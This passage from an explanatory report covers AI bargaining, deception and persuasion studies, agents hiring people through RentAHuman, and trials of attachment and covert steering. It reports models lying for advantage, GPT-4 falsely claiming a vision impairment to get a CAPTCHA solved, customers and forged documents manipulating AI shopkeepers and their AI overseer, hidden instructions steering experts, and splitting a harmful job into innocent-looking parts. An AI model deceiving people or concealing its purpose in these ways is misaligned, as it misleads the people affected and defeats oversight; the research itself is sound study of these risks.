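2. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first after one delay. The remaining 40 would be worth 16 to the second player.
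3. At the start, the first player would need to offer only about 16.

Almost nobody offered so little. Participants bargained with another person in one condition and with GPT-5.4 in another. In a third, the AI's points could add to another participant's pay.

| Counterpart | Average opening offer from people (points) | Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
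| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whose points could go to a participant | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered other people, but were just as willing to accept a low offer from the AI as from a person. They accepted many more of the AI's low offers when its points could go to a participant. Fu and colleagues suggest that people cared about the person who might lose out. However, the researchers had told participants only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings, so some may have accepted because they mistakenly believed that the points they left to the AI would come back to them.

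Neither people nor GPT-5.4 came out clearly ahead. When people made the opening offer, they kept an average of 61.8 points and GPT-5.4 accepted 84.6% of the time, so they earned roughly 52 points per offer. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, keeping 60 for itself, and people accepted 86.2% of its offers, so it also earned about 52. Going first affected earnings more than being human or AI did.

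The AI also turned down money, as people did. It refused about one in six opening offers and then usually made a generous counteroffer. In 40 of 41 cases, the counteroffer would have left it with less, after the cost of delay, than the offer it had refused. A bargainer known to refuse low offers even at its own expense can get better ones, but GPT-5.4 had no memory from one round to the next, so it could not build such a reputation on purpose.

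Fu and colleagues also review earlier work, which has mixed findings on whether being an AI helps in bargaining. Erlei and colleagues found that many people would rather face a human than an AI, even if it cost them money. In experiments by Shen and Jin, shoppers changed their counteroffers less when they haggled with an algorithm, because they thought its prices were better informed. A seller can change what buyers believe without making an argument if they trust it to know the right price.

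### Reading and misleading a counterpart

Lying seems to help a little in bargaining tests. In PieArena's contests between models, another language model checked each bargainer's messages for lies. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between their lie rates went with an extra 1.9 points, or £1.90 of the £100 at stake over the bicycle. Grok 4 bargained well despite its low lie rate.

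Models often lied more when price was the only issue. OpenAI's o4-mini lied in 46.8% of those cases, compared with 6.4% when the two sides had several terms to settle. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price depends on claims the other side can't check, such as urgent deadlines or offers from elsewhere.

However, PieArena can't measure the most dangerous lies, which change how much the other side thinks a deal is worth. Its instructions tell both sides in advance what every deal is worth to them, so a lie about the bicycle or the shop can't raise the buyer's limit from £500 to £600. It can only affect how they divide the £100. The games in Osaka and at DeepMind had fixed values too, so none of these tests covers this form of deception, which could make bargaining a much stronger route to influence.

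AISI has tested a different kind of deception in conversation games with 16,000 people. One player holds secret information that the other tries to draw out, and either may mislead the other. Participants had an incentive to keep the secret if they thought their partner was an AI. In her talk, Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting it, but she gave no scores to show how large their advantage is. The game also rewards both passing for a person and getting someone to reveal a fact, while a bargainer would mainly need the second skill, to learn the other side's walk-away value.

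Other tests suggest that models are better at working out hidden information than at hiding it. In *The Chameleon*, a board game, most players know a secret word and give clues about it, while one player has to work it out and avoid discovery. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy, UT Austin, 2025) reports that AI players in that role guessed the word about 87% of the time. When they knew the word, they gave clues that revealed too much. A model that bargained the same way would be good at guessing the other side's limit but would reveal too much about its own.

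Finding out what someone wants by asking can be harder than guessing from clues. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested how well 124 people and OpenAI's o3 could steer the choices of a programmed target. o3 did better than people when the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. When the persuader had to find this out first, people did better and o3 did no better than chance. Because the target was a simple program, o3 could not make up for this weakness by being generally convincing.

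When an AI lies, the text of the conversation may show little sign of it. *RogueAI* (2026) cites research showing that a model can internally represent an intention to deceive while its replies look cooperative. The paper presents an online game in which people question AI agents to work out which one has permission to lie. Players know that one of the agents may be lying, but a customer haggling with a company's chatbot would not usually get that warning.

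People can also credit an AI's conversation for results that have another cause. Meta's CICERO system beat people at Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a later study found that CICERO's wins came more from good strategy than from communication, at which human players were still better.

### Companies and colleagues

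Companies were using software to bargain before today's chatbots existed. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as users of AI agents for supplier deals. Walmart's early system, from Pactum, negotiated with suppliers through a scripted chat. In a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Van Hoek and colleagues reported that the system's first pilot, in Canada, reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay.

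Much of those savings may have come from negotiating at all, because Walmart used the software for smaller suppliers with whom its staff had little time to negotiate. The savings therefore don't show that the software bargained better than a skilled buyer. Software can profitably handle thousands of negotiations too small to justify a buyer's time. The suppliers also had good reason to engage, because Walmart was already a customer. An unknown AI agent that emailed the same firms would probably get far fewer replies.

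Jared Curhan, a senior author on the MIT study, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude. A small supplier that depends on one large customer is in that position. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Huang with the roles reversed, in which people played retailers and language models played suppliers. Most results resembled those between humans, but the models got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk.

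Shoppers also bargain with such software. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a chatbot used by the clothing retailer ASOS, and an agent that haggles on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Neither example shows whether buyers end up worse off than they would with a fixed price.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, versions of Claude spent a week in December 2025 bargaining with one another to buy and sell belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. The employees, who had all agreed to this in advance, then brought one another the goods that the agents had traded.

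Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some employees had a stronger Claude model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got better prices, both buying and selling, but people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Nobody could easily see what a better agent would have got them. The differences came to a few dollars per item. As in the bicycle example, better bargaining moved prices within a range that both sides accepted. Over thousands of purchases, people with weaker agents could lose a substantial amount without noticing.

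### A shopkeeper that customers could persuade

Project Vend tested whether an AI could run a shop. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat, while people did the restocking.

The customers influenced the shopkeeper more than it influenced them. They talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some goods away, including a metal cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it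 only said it would keep the request in mind. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

Claude's customers did the equivalent of getting the bicycle seller to accept less than £400. They did not have to out-bargain Claude within the range, because they could change what it believed about a fair price or about what a good shopkeeper does. A human shopkeeper knows that the rent is due whatever a customer says about fairness, but Claude had only its instructions and the conversation, much of which the customers wrote.

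Its training to be helpful probably contributed. A model trained to please the person it is talking to may treat a request for a discount as something to help with, which also fits GPT-4o's generous trades in the DeepMind game. But the customers were not typical. Many worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. They could also try as often as they liked, and repeated attempts make success more likely, as they do for an AI agent that emails thousands of people.

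Newer Claude models and better tools improved the shop's results in a second phase later in 2025, but did not solve the problem. When *The Wall Street Journal* had a similar AI shopkeeper in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give its stock away. Andon Labs then added a second AI to act as its boss, but a journalist used forged company documents to convince both systems that the board had taken away the boss's powers. The second AI was not an independent check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the first and could be fooled by the same trick.

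A rule in ordinary software would be harder to get around by persuasion. If the payment system refuses any sale below cost, a customer who convinces the shopkeeper that the goods should be free still won't get them. But someone has to know the right limit in advance, which is easier for soft drinks than for a contract with twenty terms. AI agents that recruit staff face a similar problem, because applicants can also argue for more money or easier work.

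Project Vend's losses came to a few hundred dollars, but the weakness affects any AI agent with money or authority to give away. Even if an agent can persuade a courier to carry a parcel for £15, the courier may be able to talk it into paying £50. If the courier tells others how, every copy of the agent may make the same mistake.

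## Field trials and job records of AI agents that hire people

To get a job done, an agent has to find a worker, describe the task, agree a price, pay, check the work and deal with whatever goes wrong. A courier who talks the agent into paying £50 still carries the parcel, but the agent can make worse mistakes, such as choosing someone who never turns up, sending a willing person to the wrong address, or paying for a delivery that never happened.

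### The steps of hiring

Many websites have checks meant to keep software out, so an agent may fail before it reaches any worker. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue goals that often involve people. In 2025, most of these agents couldn't get past CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that test whether a visitor is human. Some sites also required a phone number or proof of identity.

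RentAHuman, a job site that opened in February 2026, removes this obstacle by inviting agents to use it. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search for people by location and hourly rate (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). It can message one of them directly or post a job for anyone to apply for.

An AI agent that hires people still has to choose among the applicants. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that clients on ordinary gig sites rely on reviews and reputation, which are imperfect guides, and on a new site hardly anyone has either. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that an early $40 job, collecting a parcel in San Francisco, drew 30 applicants but had not been done after two days. Since people were willing to do the job for the money offered, the hirer probably failed to pick one and follow through.

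A job description has to be complete and correct, because the worker may have nobody to ask. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) mentions a posting that met this standard, in which an account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to meet a man at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The AI Village agents made a serious mistake when they recruited volunteers to clean a park in the Bronx. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, their documents gave the address of a different park three miles away. Anyone at the wrong park would have noticed sooner, but the agents found the mistake only on the fourth day of the five-day project.

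Agreeing on a price seems to be the easiest step. The median posting that Mehta and Deshkumar studied offered $25 per worker and had 29 applicants, so hirers rarely needed to haggle.

To pay workers, an agent needs real money and an accurate idea of how much it has. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a budget for an event, and the agents relied on it when they started looking for a venue. One of them negotiated by email until it learned that the venue cost $7,500. RentAHuman asks hirers to put the money in escrow, so the site holds it until the hirer approves the work. Workers can then be more confident that the money exists, but they still depend on the hirer to release it.

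When something goes wrong, the agent has to decide whether to wait, send a reminder, find someone else or give up. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent called Adi offered Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages within 24 hours and emailed him as well. It would have made more sense to ask somebody else, since the site had hundreds of thousands of people looking for work. The AI Village agents also persisted too long, spending four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up, although several people told them it had never existed.

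### Effort the hirer cannot see

Checking the work is harder, a problem economists have studied for decades as principal-agent theory. The principal wants something done and the agent is hired to do it, so when an AI hires a courier, the AI is the principal and the courier is the agent. The two want different things, and the principal can't see how hard the agent works. It sees only a result, which also depends on luck, or a report, which also depends on the agent's honesty.

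Suppose the courier's pay is w, and the time and trouble of carrying the parcel properly are worth c to him. He could instead send a false report, which takes no effort and has a probability f of passing the agent's check. If he cares only about money, he carries the parcel when w − c is at least f × w. The lowest pay that keeps him honest is therefore c ÷ (1 − f).

If a trip costs a courier £6 and a false report passes one time in five, a fee of £7.50 is enough to make the trip pay him as well as lying about it. The fee has to be £15 if a false report passes three times in five, and £30 if it passes four times in five. Most couriers aren't this calculating, and many would do the job properly with no check at all. But this calculation shows why a hirer that is easy to fool may have to pay more for the same work.

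The prospect of future jobs also helps. If the courier expects later work worth £15 to him and would lose it if caught, £15 in pay is enough even when four in five false reports go undetected. A company can make the promise of later work believable by staying in business for years, which an AI agent with a new account under a made-up name can't easily do.

AI agents usually rely on photographs to check work they can't see in person. On RentAHuman, a worker typically uploads a photo with a time or location attached, and the agent reviews it before releasing the money. But the worker chooses what to photograph, and may send an old or fake picture. Even a genuine picture can leave out most of what matters. It can show flowers on a reception desk, but not whether the courier was rude to the receptionist. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer pays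 for the one it can measure, workers have a reason to neglect the others.

The agent also has to understand what it is looking at. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) reports that a guest at an AI Village event in San Francisco in June 2026 held a coat hanger up to the camera. One agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle. Image recognition is usually better than this, but an agent that is so confident when it is wrong could pay for work that doesn't match what it asked for.

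At an earlier AI Village event, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to order cheese pizza for the guests, and three cheese pizzas arrived a few minutes later. They were leftovers from a nearby running group that knew nothing about the order. An agent that checked only whether the guests had pizza would have wrongly concluded that its order had worked.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined what evidence hirers ask for. He collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and two people independently coded each one. The table shows how many of the 779 listings that advertised a task required each kind of evidence.

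| What the listing asked for | Listings | Share of 779 |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 450 | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
| A photograph | 289 | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 241 | 30.9% |
| A video | 207 | 26.6% |
| Repeated work or checks on separate occasions | 151 | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 83 | 10.7% |

Hirers didn't ask for proof of location in more than three-quarters of the jobs that involved physical action, even assuming that every request for such proof came from one of those jobs. Some hirers may have thought a photograph was enough. Others may not have considered how easily someone could do the job from home.

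An agent could ask for more proof, but the worker may then have to reveal a name, an address or a personal account to a stranger. It could also hire a second person to check on the first, though it can't see that person's effort either. If it hires two people separately and compares their answers, both would have to invent the same lie to fool it. This works well for checking facts, such as whether a shop is open, and less well for errands that only one person can do.

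Workers, in turn, risk doing a job without being paid. A member of Mehta and Deshkumar's team applied for a RentAHuman job to follow a public Instagram page, then followed it and sent a screenshot. The hirer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed in their data, 35 had no worker recorded. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that hirers often take the work and disappear, but the records would look the same if hirers had closed the jobs without anyone doing them.

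### The TaskRabbit worker in 2023

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from a report on GPT-4's risks, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. Before the release, a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. During one test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to ask for help.

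The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

The human testers did much of the rest of the work. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a person carried out its actions on the website and passed messages between it and the worker. The testers had also suggested TaskRabbit and provided the account. GPT-4 mainly handled the conversation. Checking the work was trivial because the website either accepts or rejects a CAPTCHA answer. OpenAI concluded in its report that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

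GPT-4 made up the excuse about eyesight itself, so the episode does show a model lying to a worker when the truth might have made it fail the task, but it is weak evidence that a model of that time could have hired anyone without human help.

### RentAHuman's claims and the independent counts

RentAHuman lets an AI agent hire people through software, which testers did by hand for GPT-4. The site opened at the start of February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. On 18 February, Semafor wrote that it had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

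Rogers, the *WIRED* reporter, made nothing in two days of looking for work on RentAHuman, according to his account in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). He lowered his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, starting with one that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it, and never heard back.

Mehta and Deshkumar's count helps to explain his experience. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 postings that the site made public. The homepage was showing 12,049 "total bounties", the site's word for jobs. One posting can have room for many workers, and the places in the 303 postings added up to exactly 12,049. The homepage was therefore probably counting places, so a single posting for 500 people to follow a social media account would count as 500 jobs. If so, the 11,000 "job advertisements" in the news two days earlier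 may have been only about 300 postings.

| | What the company claimed | What others counted |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 539,000 in February 2026, more than 787,000 profiles by December | More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates (second-hand report) |
| Jobs on offer | 12,049 on 20 February | 303 postings with 12,049 places |
| Jobs done | More than 5,500 by March | 37 postings marked completed on 20 February, 35 of them with no worker recorded; no bookings on any profile (second-hand report) |

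The second-hand report is *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post in which Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. According to the post, a researcher named Christopher Helm downloaded the site's unprotected internal data and saw a zero under "Total Bookings" on every profile. That contradicts the founders' claim to Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs.

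Helm and the founders could both be partly right. Agents can book a person directly or post a job for applicants, and the number on a profile may count only direct bookings. Helm also downloaded his data in February, while the founders' figure is from March. But Mehta and Deshkumar also found few signs of completed work. One table in their paper gives the share of places filled as 0.8%, while the text gives 295 filled places, or 2.4%.

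Some people did get work. Landes names the head of an AI start-up, whom the site paid for a small technical check. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Futurism reports that holding up signs in public became the usual job. One man in Tokyo stood at a busy crossing with a poster saying that an AI had hired him. Jobs like this avoid most of the difficulty of checking that the work was done, because the photograph that proves it is also the publicity the hirer wants. We can therefore learn little from them about errands whose results a photograph can't show.

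The company has since tried other things, including data collection for AI and robotics companies and a laundromat with an AI manager, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator. The profile also repeats a founder's claim that the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. The site takes a cut of each payment from hirers, but it also charges workers $9.99 a month for a verified account. About 2,000 workers paying that fee could have produced the whole sum, even if agents were hiring few people.

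By December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, was aimed at human customers at least as much as at agents. It offered sign campaigns, design comparisons and tests of new products, with the option to "let your AI agent make the match". Nobody outside the company has published results for these services or for the laundromat. When YeckehZaare checked two direct rivals in August 2026, one had no open jobs and the other had four.

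### How many jobs came from agents acting alone

Mehta and Deshkumar could see how each of the 303 postings had reached RentAHuman. The ordinary website was used for 204, and channels meant for software were used for the other 99, about a third. The 99 are a minimum count of automated postings, since a program can also operate a browser and look like a person.

Some of the 99 were clearly automatic. One account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds, and another gave return addresses that work only on the computer that sent them. But a person can write a job description and have a simple script post it 20 times. To count as an agent acting alone, a language model would have to decide it needed a worker and hire one without anybody's approval. The data don't record who made the decision to hire.

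The site's own labels don't reliably show which postings came from AI agents. In February, 300 of the 303 postings were labelled "human", including all 99 from the software channels. By the end of May, YeckehZaare found 72 task listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot and 676 labelled human. Nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 listings came from only 20 names, one of which accounted for half.

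If the labels are reliable, three-quarters of the 72 agent listings were for work in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human ones. Only two of the 72 included a request for proof of location. YeckehZaare treats the difference in physical work as a hypothesis to test, because he chose the main comparison after seeing the data and because 30 of the 72 listings were in a single category, research fieldwork.

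Reporters who investigated supposed AI agents tended to find a person behind them. Rogers described supposedly independent bots whose founders micromanaged them to promote AI start-ups. According to Artificial Studio, *Die Zeit* traced three people who said that a bot called Memeothy had hired them, but all three had approached the bot themselves through another site. The newspaper also wrote to the bot on RentAHuman and waited more than a week for an answer, far longer than a language model normally needs.

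So the number of jobs that agents placed entirely on their own is unknown. In February it could have been as low as zero or as high as the 99 jobs that came through software channels plus any that came through an automated browser.

### A shop and three public events

Researchers who run an agent themselves can see who made each decision. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop in Project Vend, set up a larger shop in San Francisco in 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to the company, Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. Andon Labs had rented the premises and was the legal employer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so Luna could hardly have been the legal employer.

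Shop staff are easier to supervise than strangers on an errand. They come back every day, have months of wages to lose, and do work that shows up in sales and complaints. Applicants could also see that a real company was offering the job. Luna's success in hiring is therefore evidence that an AI can recruit within a business that people have set up for it, but weaker evidence that an agent with only an email account and £50 could do the same.

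The AI Village is closer to that case, because its agents have had to find people with no obligation to them. They have organised three public events.

| Event | Who was interested | Who came | What it cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story reading in a San Francisco park, June 2025 | 8 sign-ups two days before, against an aim of 100 guests | 23 | No budget; a free public park | Staff chose a park over a venue and supplied a livestreamer; a volunteer hosted |
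| Park clean-ups in New York and San Francisco, February 2026 | 13 volunteers | Not given | Not given | Volunteers recruited friends and organised themselves |
| Showcase in San Francisco, June 2026 | More than 70 sign-ups | 15 | Venue hire, food and printing; total not given | An experienced organiser signed the rental agreement, shopped and hosted |

In 26 days, the agents sent only eight emails to venues for the story reading. When a library in Oakland didn't answer, they decided to phone it, but they couldn't make calls, so a visitor to their chat offered to call for them. AI Digest records that a staff member eventually told them to stop looking, pick a public park without a permit and concentrate on getting people to come. Staff also had to tell them that some events in their memory had never happened.

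The agents found their own host. One of them asked for a volunteer on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo replied. She read out the story while the guests voted on how it should continue. An agent with no money got a stranger to work for it for an afternoon, which is a larger request than any tested in the petition or donation experiments.

It is hard to say what attracted the guests. Some probably came because AI Digest promoted the evening as the first event that AI had ever organised. That novelty would wear off as more agents invited strangers to events.

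The park clean-ups relied more on the cause. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. Then someone called Alice found the project, publicised it on Tumblr and put together a group of four. Another volunteer said the agents' article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. This fits the finding from the petition experiments that an AI gets people to act mainly when they already support the cause. AI Digest's account of the project was written by a Claude model and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. It gives no turnout for the planned clean-up, but reports that Alice cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative before the planned date.

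By June 2026 the agents had newer models, a budget, a real venue and an announcement in AI Digest's newsletter, and Schiavo assisted them from the start. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, a lower attendance than at the previous year's event. The two events differed in too many ways to show that the agents had become worse at attracting people. About four in five of those who signed up did not come, which suggests that experiments that measure only clicks may overstate how much an AI changes what people do. Free events often have many no-shows, and without a similar event organised by people, nobody can say how many of these were due to the AI.

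The agents planned the evening well but struggled to keep up once it began. One took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue. Another went silent in the middle of a demonstration, and Schiavo called its name, then suggested that the others improvise. She could rescue the evening because she understood its purpose. She had also handled the shopping and the printing, even though her own printer broke.

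### Splitting a job into innocent parts

No one in these projects was asked to do harm. Most people would refuse a harmful job, which limits what an agent could get done by hiring people. But an agent could divide the job into parts that each look innocent and hire a different person for each one.

Splitting a job among several workers hides its purpose only if none of them can guess it from their own part or learn about the other parts before the job is finished, whether by asking questions, meeting another worker or reading the news. Someone has to put the results together, and that person sees more than the others. The job site, the payment company and any suppliers must also fail to connect the parts. Some jobs can't be split this way because they include a step that would alarm anyone asked to do it.

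The first kind of ignorance is easy to arrange because, as Mehta and Deshkumar note, a posting gives workers their own instructions and nothing about the larger aim. Seven of the postings they found came from an automated system that paid people to make phone calls, for example to ask a public library about its opening hours, and send the answers to a web address. The calls were probably a test of a fact-checking system, but the workers had no way of knowing who wanted the information or why.

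That evidence covers only a single small task. Mehta and Deshkumar describe scenarios in which a hirer might combine several tasks, but they did not observe any set of postings that was harmful in combination. They also found postings that were fairly open about seeking dishonest work, and dozens of people applied for some of them. If enough people will knowingly take such work, a hirer has less need to hide its purpose, and the workers' ignorance matters less than the argument assumes.

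Splitting a job also makes it less likely to succeed. Suppose a job has ten necessary parts, and each worker has an 80% chance of doing their part properly. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Hiring two people for every part raises that chance to 66%, but it also doubles the number of people who might become suspicious and tell somebody. If each worker independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does falls from 60% with ten workers to 36% with twenty.

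These numbers are invented, and an agent would do better if it could check each part and replace whoever had failed. But agents are weak at checking, and workers who don't know the purpose of the job can't help with it. If a locker is full, someone who knows only its number may leave the parcel on the floor, but they would knock on a neighbour's door if they knew the parcel held an inhaler.

A job site is in a much better position than the workers to see how the parts of a job fit together. Using only public data, Mehta and Deshkumar could link postings that came from the same account or reused the same wording. They also tested seven simple rules for catching suspicious postings, which flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm. But the rules are applied to one posting at a time, so they would miss parts that look innocent separately. A hirer could also spread the parts over several accounts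 or sites, so no single company would see them all.

Human organisers can divide up a job too. Software could make this easier by writing hundreds of instructions and following up on every one. But so far, agents have been bad at keeping track of many people at once, even when the job was cleaning a park and the people wanted to help.

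## Month-long studies and chat records of reliance on AI

Nearly all the people whom AI agents have hired or recruited so far were strangers to them. An agent has an easier task with someone who consults it every day, because that person already reads what it writes and often does what it suggests.

### What repeated contact adds

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, but a system that someone uses every day can renew it. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next month. The total shift levels off just under 17 points (10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on). This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful because Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

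People also tell a regular AI adviser about their debts, quarrels and fears, which a stranger would have to guess. Once they are in the habit of asking it, it no longer has to win their attention, which is the main obstacle to persuading strangers. People who ask for advice often have no firm view yet, so the adviser doesn't have to talk them out of one. Gausen argues that influence accumulates over repeated contact and considers randomised trials with real people the best way to measure it.

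### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford ran a trial of this kind in spring 2025. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half talked about personal matters such as health or relationships, and the rest debated UK policy. About nine in ten participants finished the four weeks.

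The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama that the researchers could make warmer or colder. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the team found a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the chatbot's replies seek closeness when added and avoid it when subtracted. At its warmest, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while at its coldest it was formal and impersonal. The researchers used five strengths of steering. They preferred this method to written instructions because users can talk a model out of following those. In a test where simulated users asked for a different manner, models given only written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

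| Outcome (scale from 0 to 100) | Models that sought closeness, compared with those that avoided it | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not clearly different from zero | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
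| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

After the last session, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate study, people who had talked with it only once had about half the odds of saying goodbye, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The warmer models as a group did not get clearly more goodbyes than the colder ones. Moderately warm models got the most, but the coldest one also got many, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards. Some participants probably said goodbye only to be polite.

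Kirk and colleagues compare the results to dependence, drawing on psychologists' distinction between liking something and wanting it. The two normally rise and fall together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In the trial, people enjoyed the warmer models less over time but became sadder about parting with them. The warmer models lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, but the researchers detected no improvement in emotional health or loneliness after four weeks of use.

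The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret because they sorted everyone into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and random variation would put some people in each group. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a model that sought closeness instead of one that avoided it, about one more person showed the pattern. When people also talked about personal matters instead of policy, it was one more for every 11.

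Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison to addiction has limits. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, but the warmest chatbot put people off. Serious addiction also does obvious harm, while a chatbot that brings no benefit may only take up time that people could have spent with friends. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both their daily chat and a paid daily routine. Losing the routine could have saddened some of them whichever model they had.

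The trial did not test whether attached users would do more of what a chatbot asked. Its closest measure was reliance, which combined wanting to talk to the chatbot about problems with having used its information or advice that week. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters raised it by 8.6. The effect of personal conversation grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If people take their personal problems to both, a companion app may therefore have less of an advantage over an ordinary assistant than its design suggests.

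Ordinary assistants are already fairly warm. Attachment peaked at half the trial's maximum steering strength, and the median model released in 2025 scored a little over a quarter on the same scale. But the steering also made the model more likely to agree with users, so some of the attachment may have come from being agreed with.

### How an agent swayed experts

Professionals who use AI at work might be harder to influence, since they know the subject and have little reason to become attached. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what causes what. They analysed data for a fictional farming co-operative with help from an AI coding agent. They had to estimate whether an advice service made farms more productive,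 then recommend expanding or ending it.

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), participants faced four decisions during their task, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that answer honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

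Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Since half would have chosen that side by chance, the agent's preference changed the outcome of about 36 decisions in every 100. The paper's main figure is that people picked an answer 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Of the people who had already taken a side before the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

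The coin flips had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured a recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, which could be chance in a sample of 50. But the four earlier coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, an agent could steer a conclusion by influencing the method, without arguing for the conclusion.

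The experts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but Cornelißen reports that none of them suspected that the agent had been given a side. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that they missed the agent's influence, because people justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it. They would probably do the same if the idea had come from a colleague.

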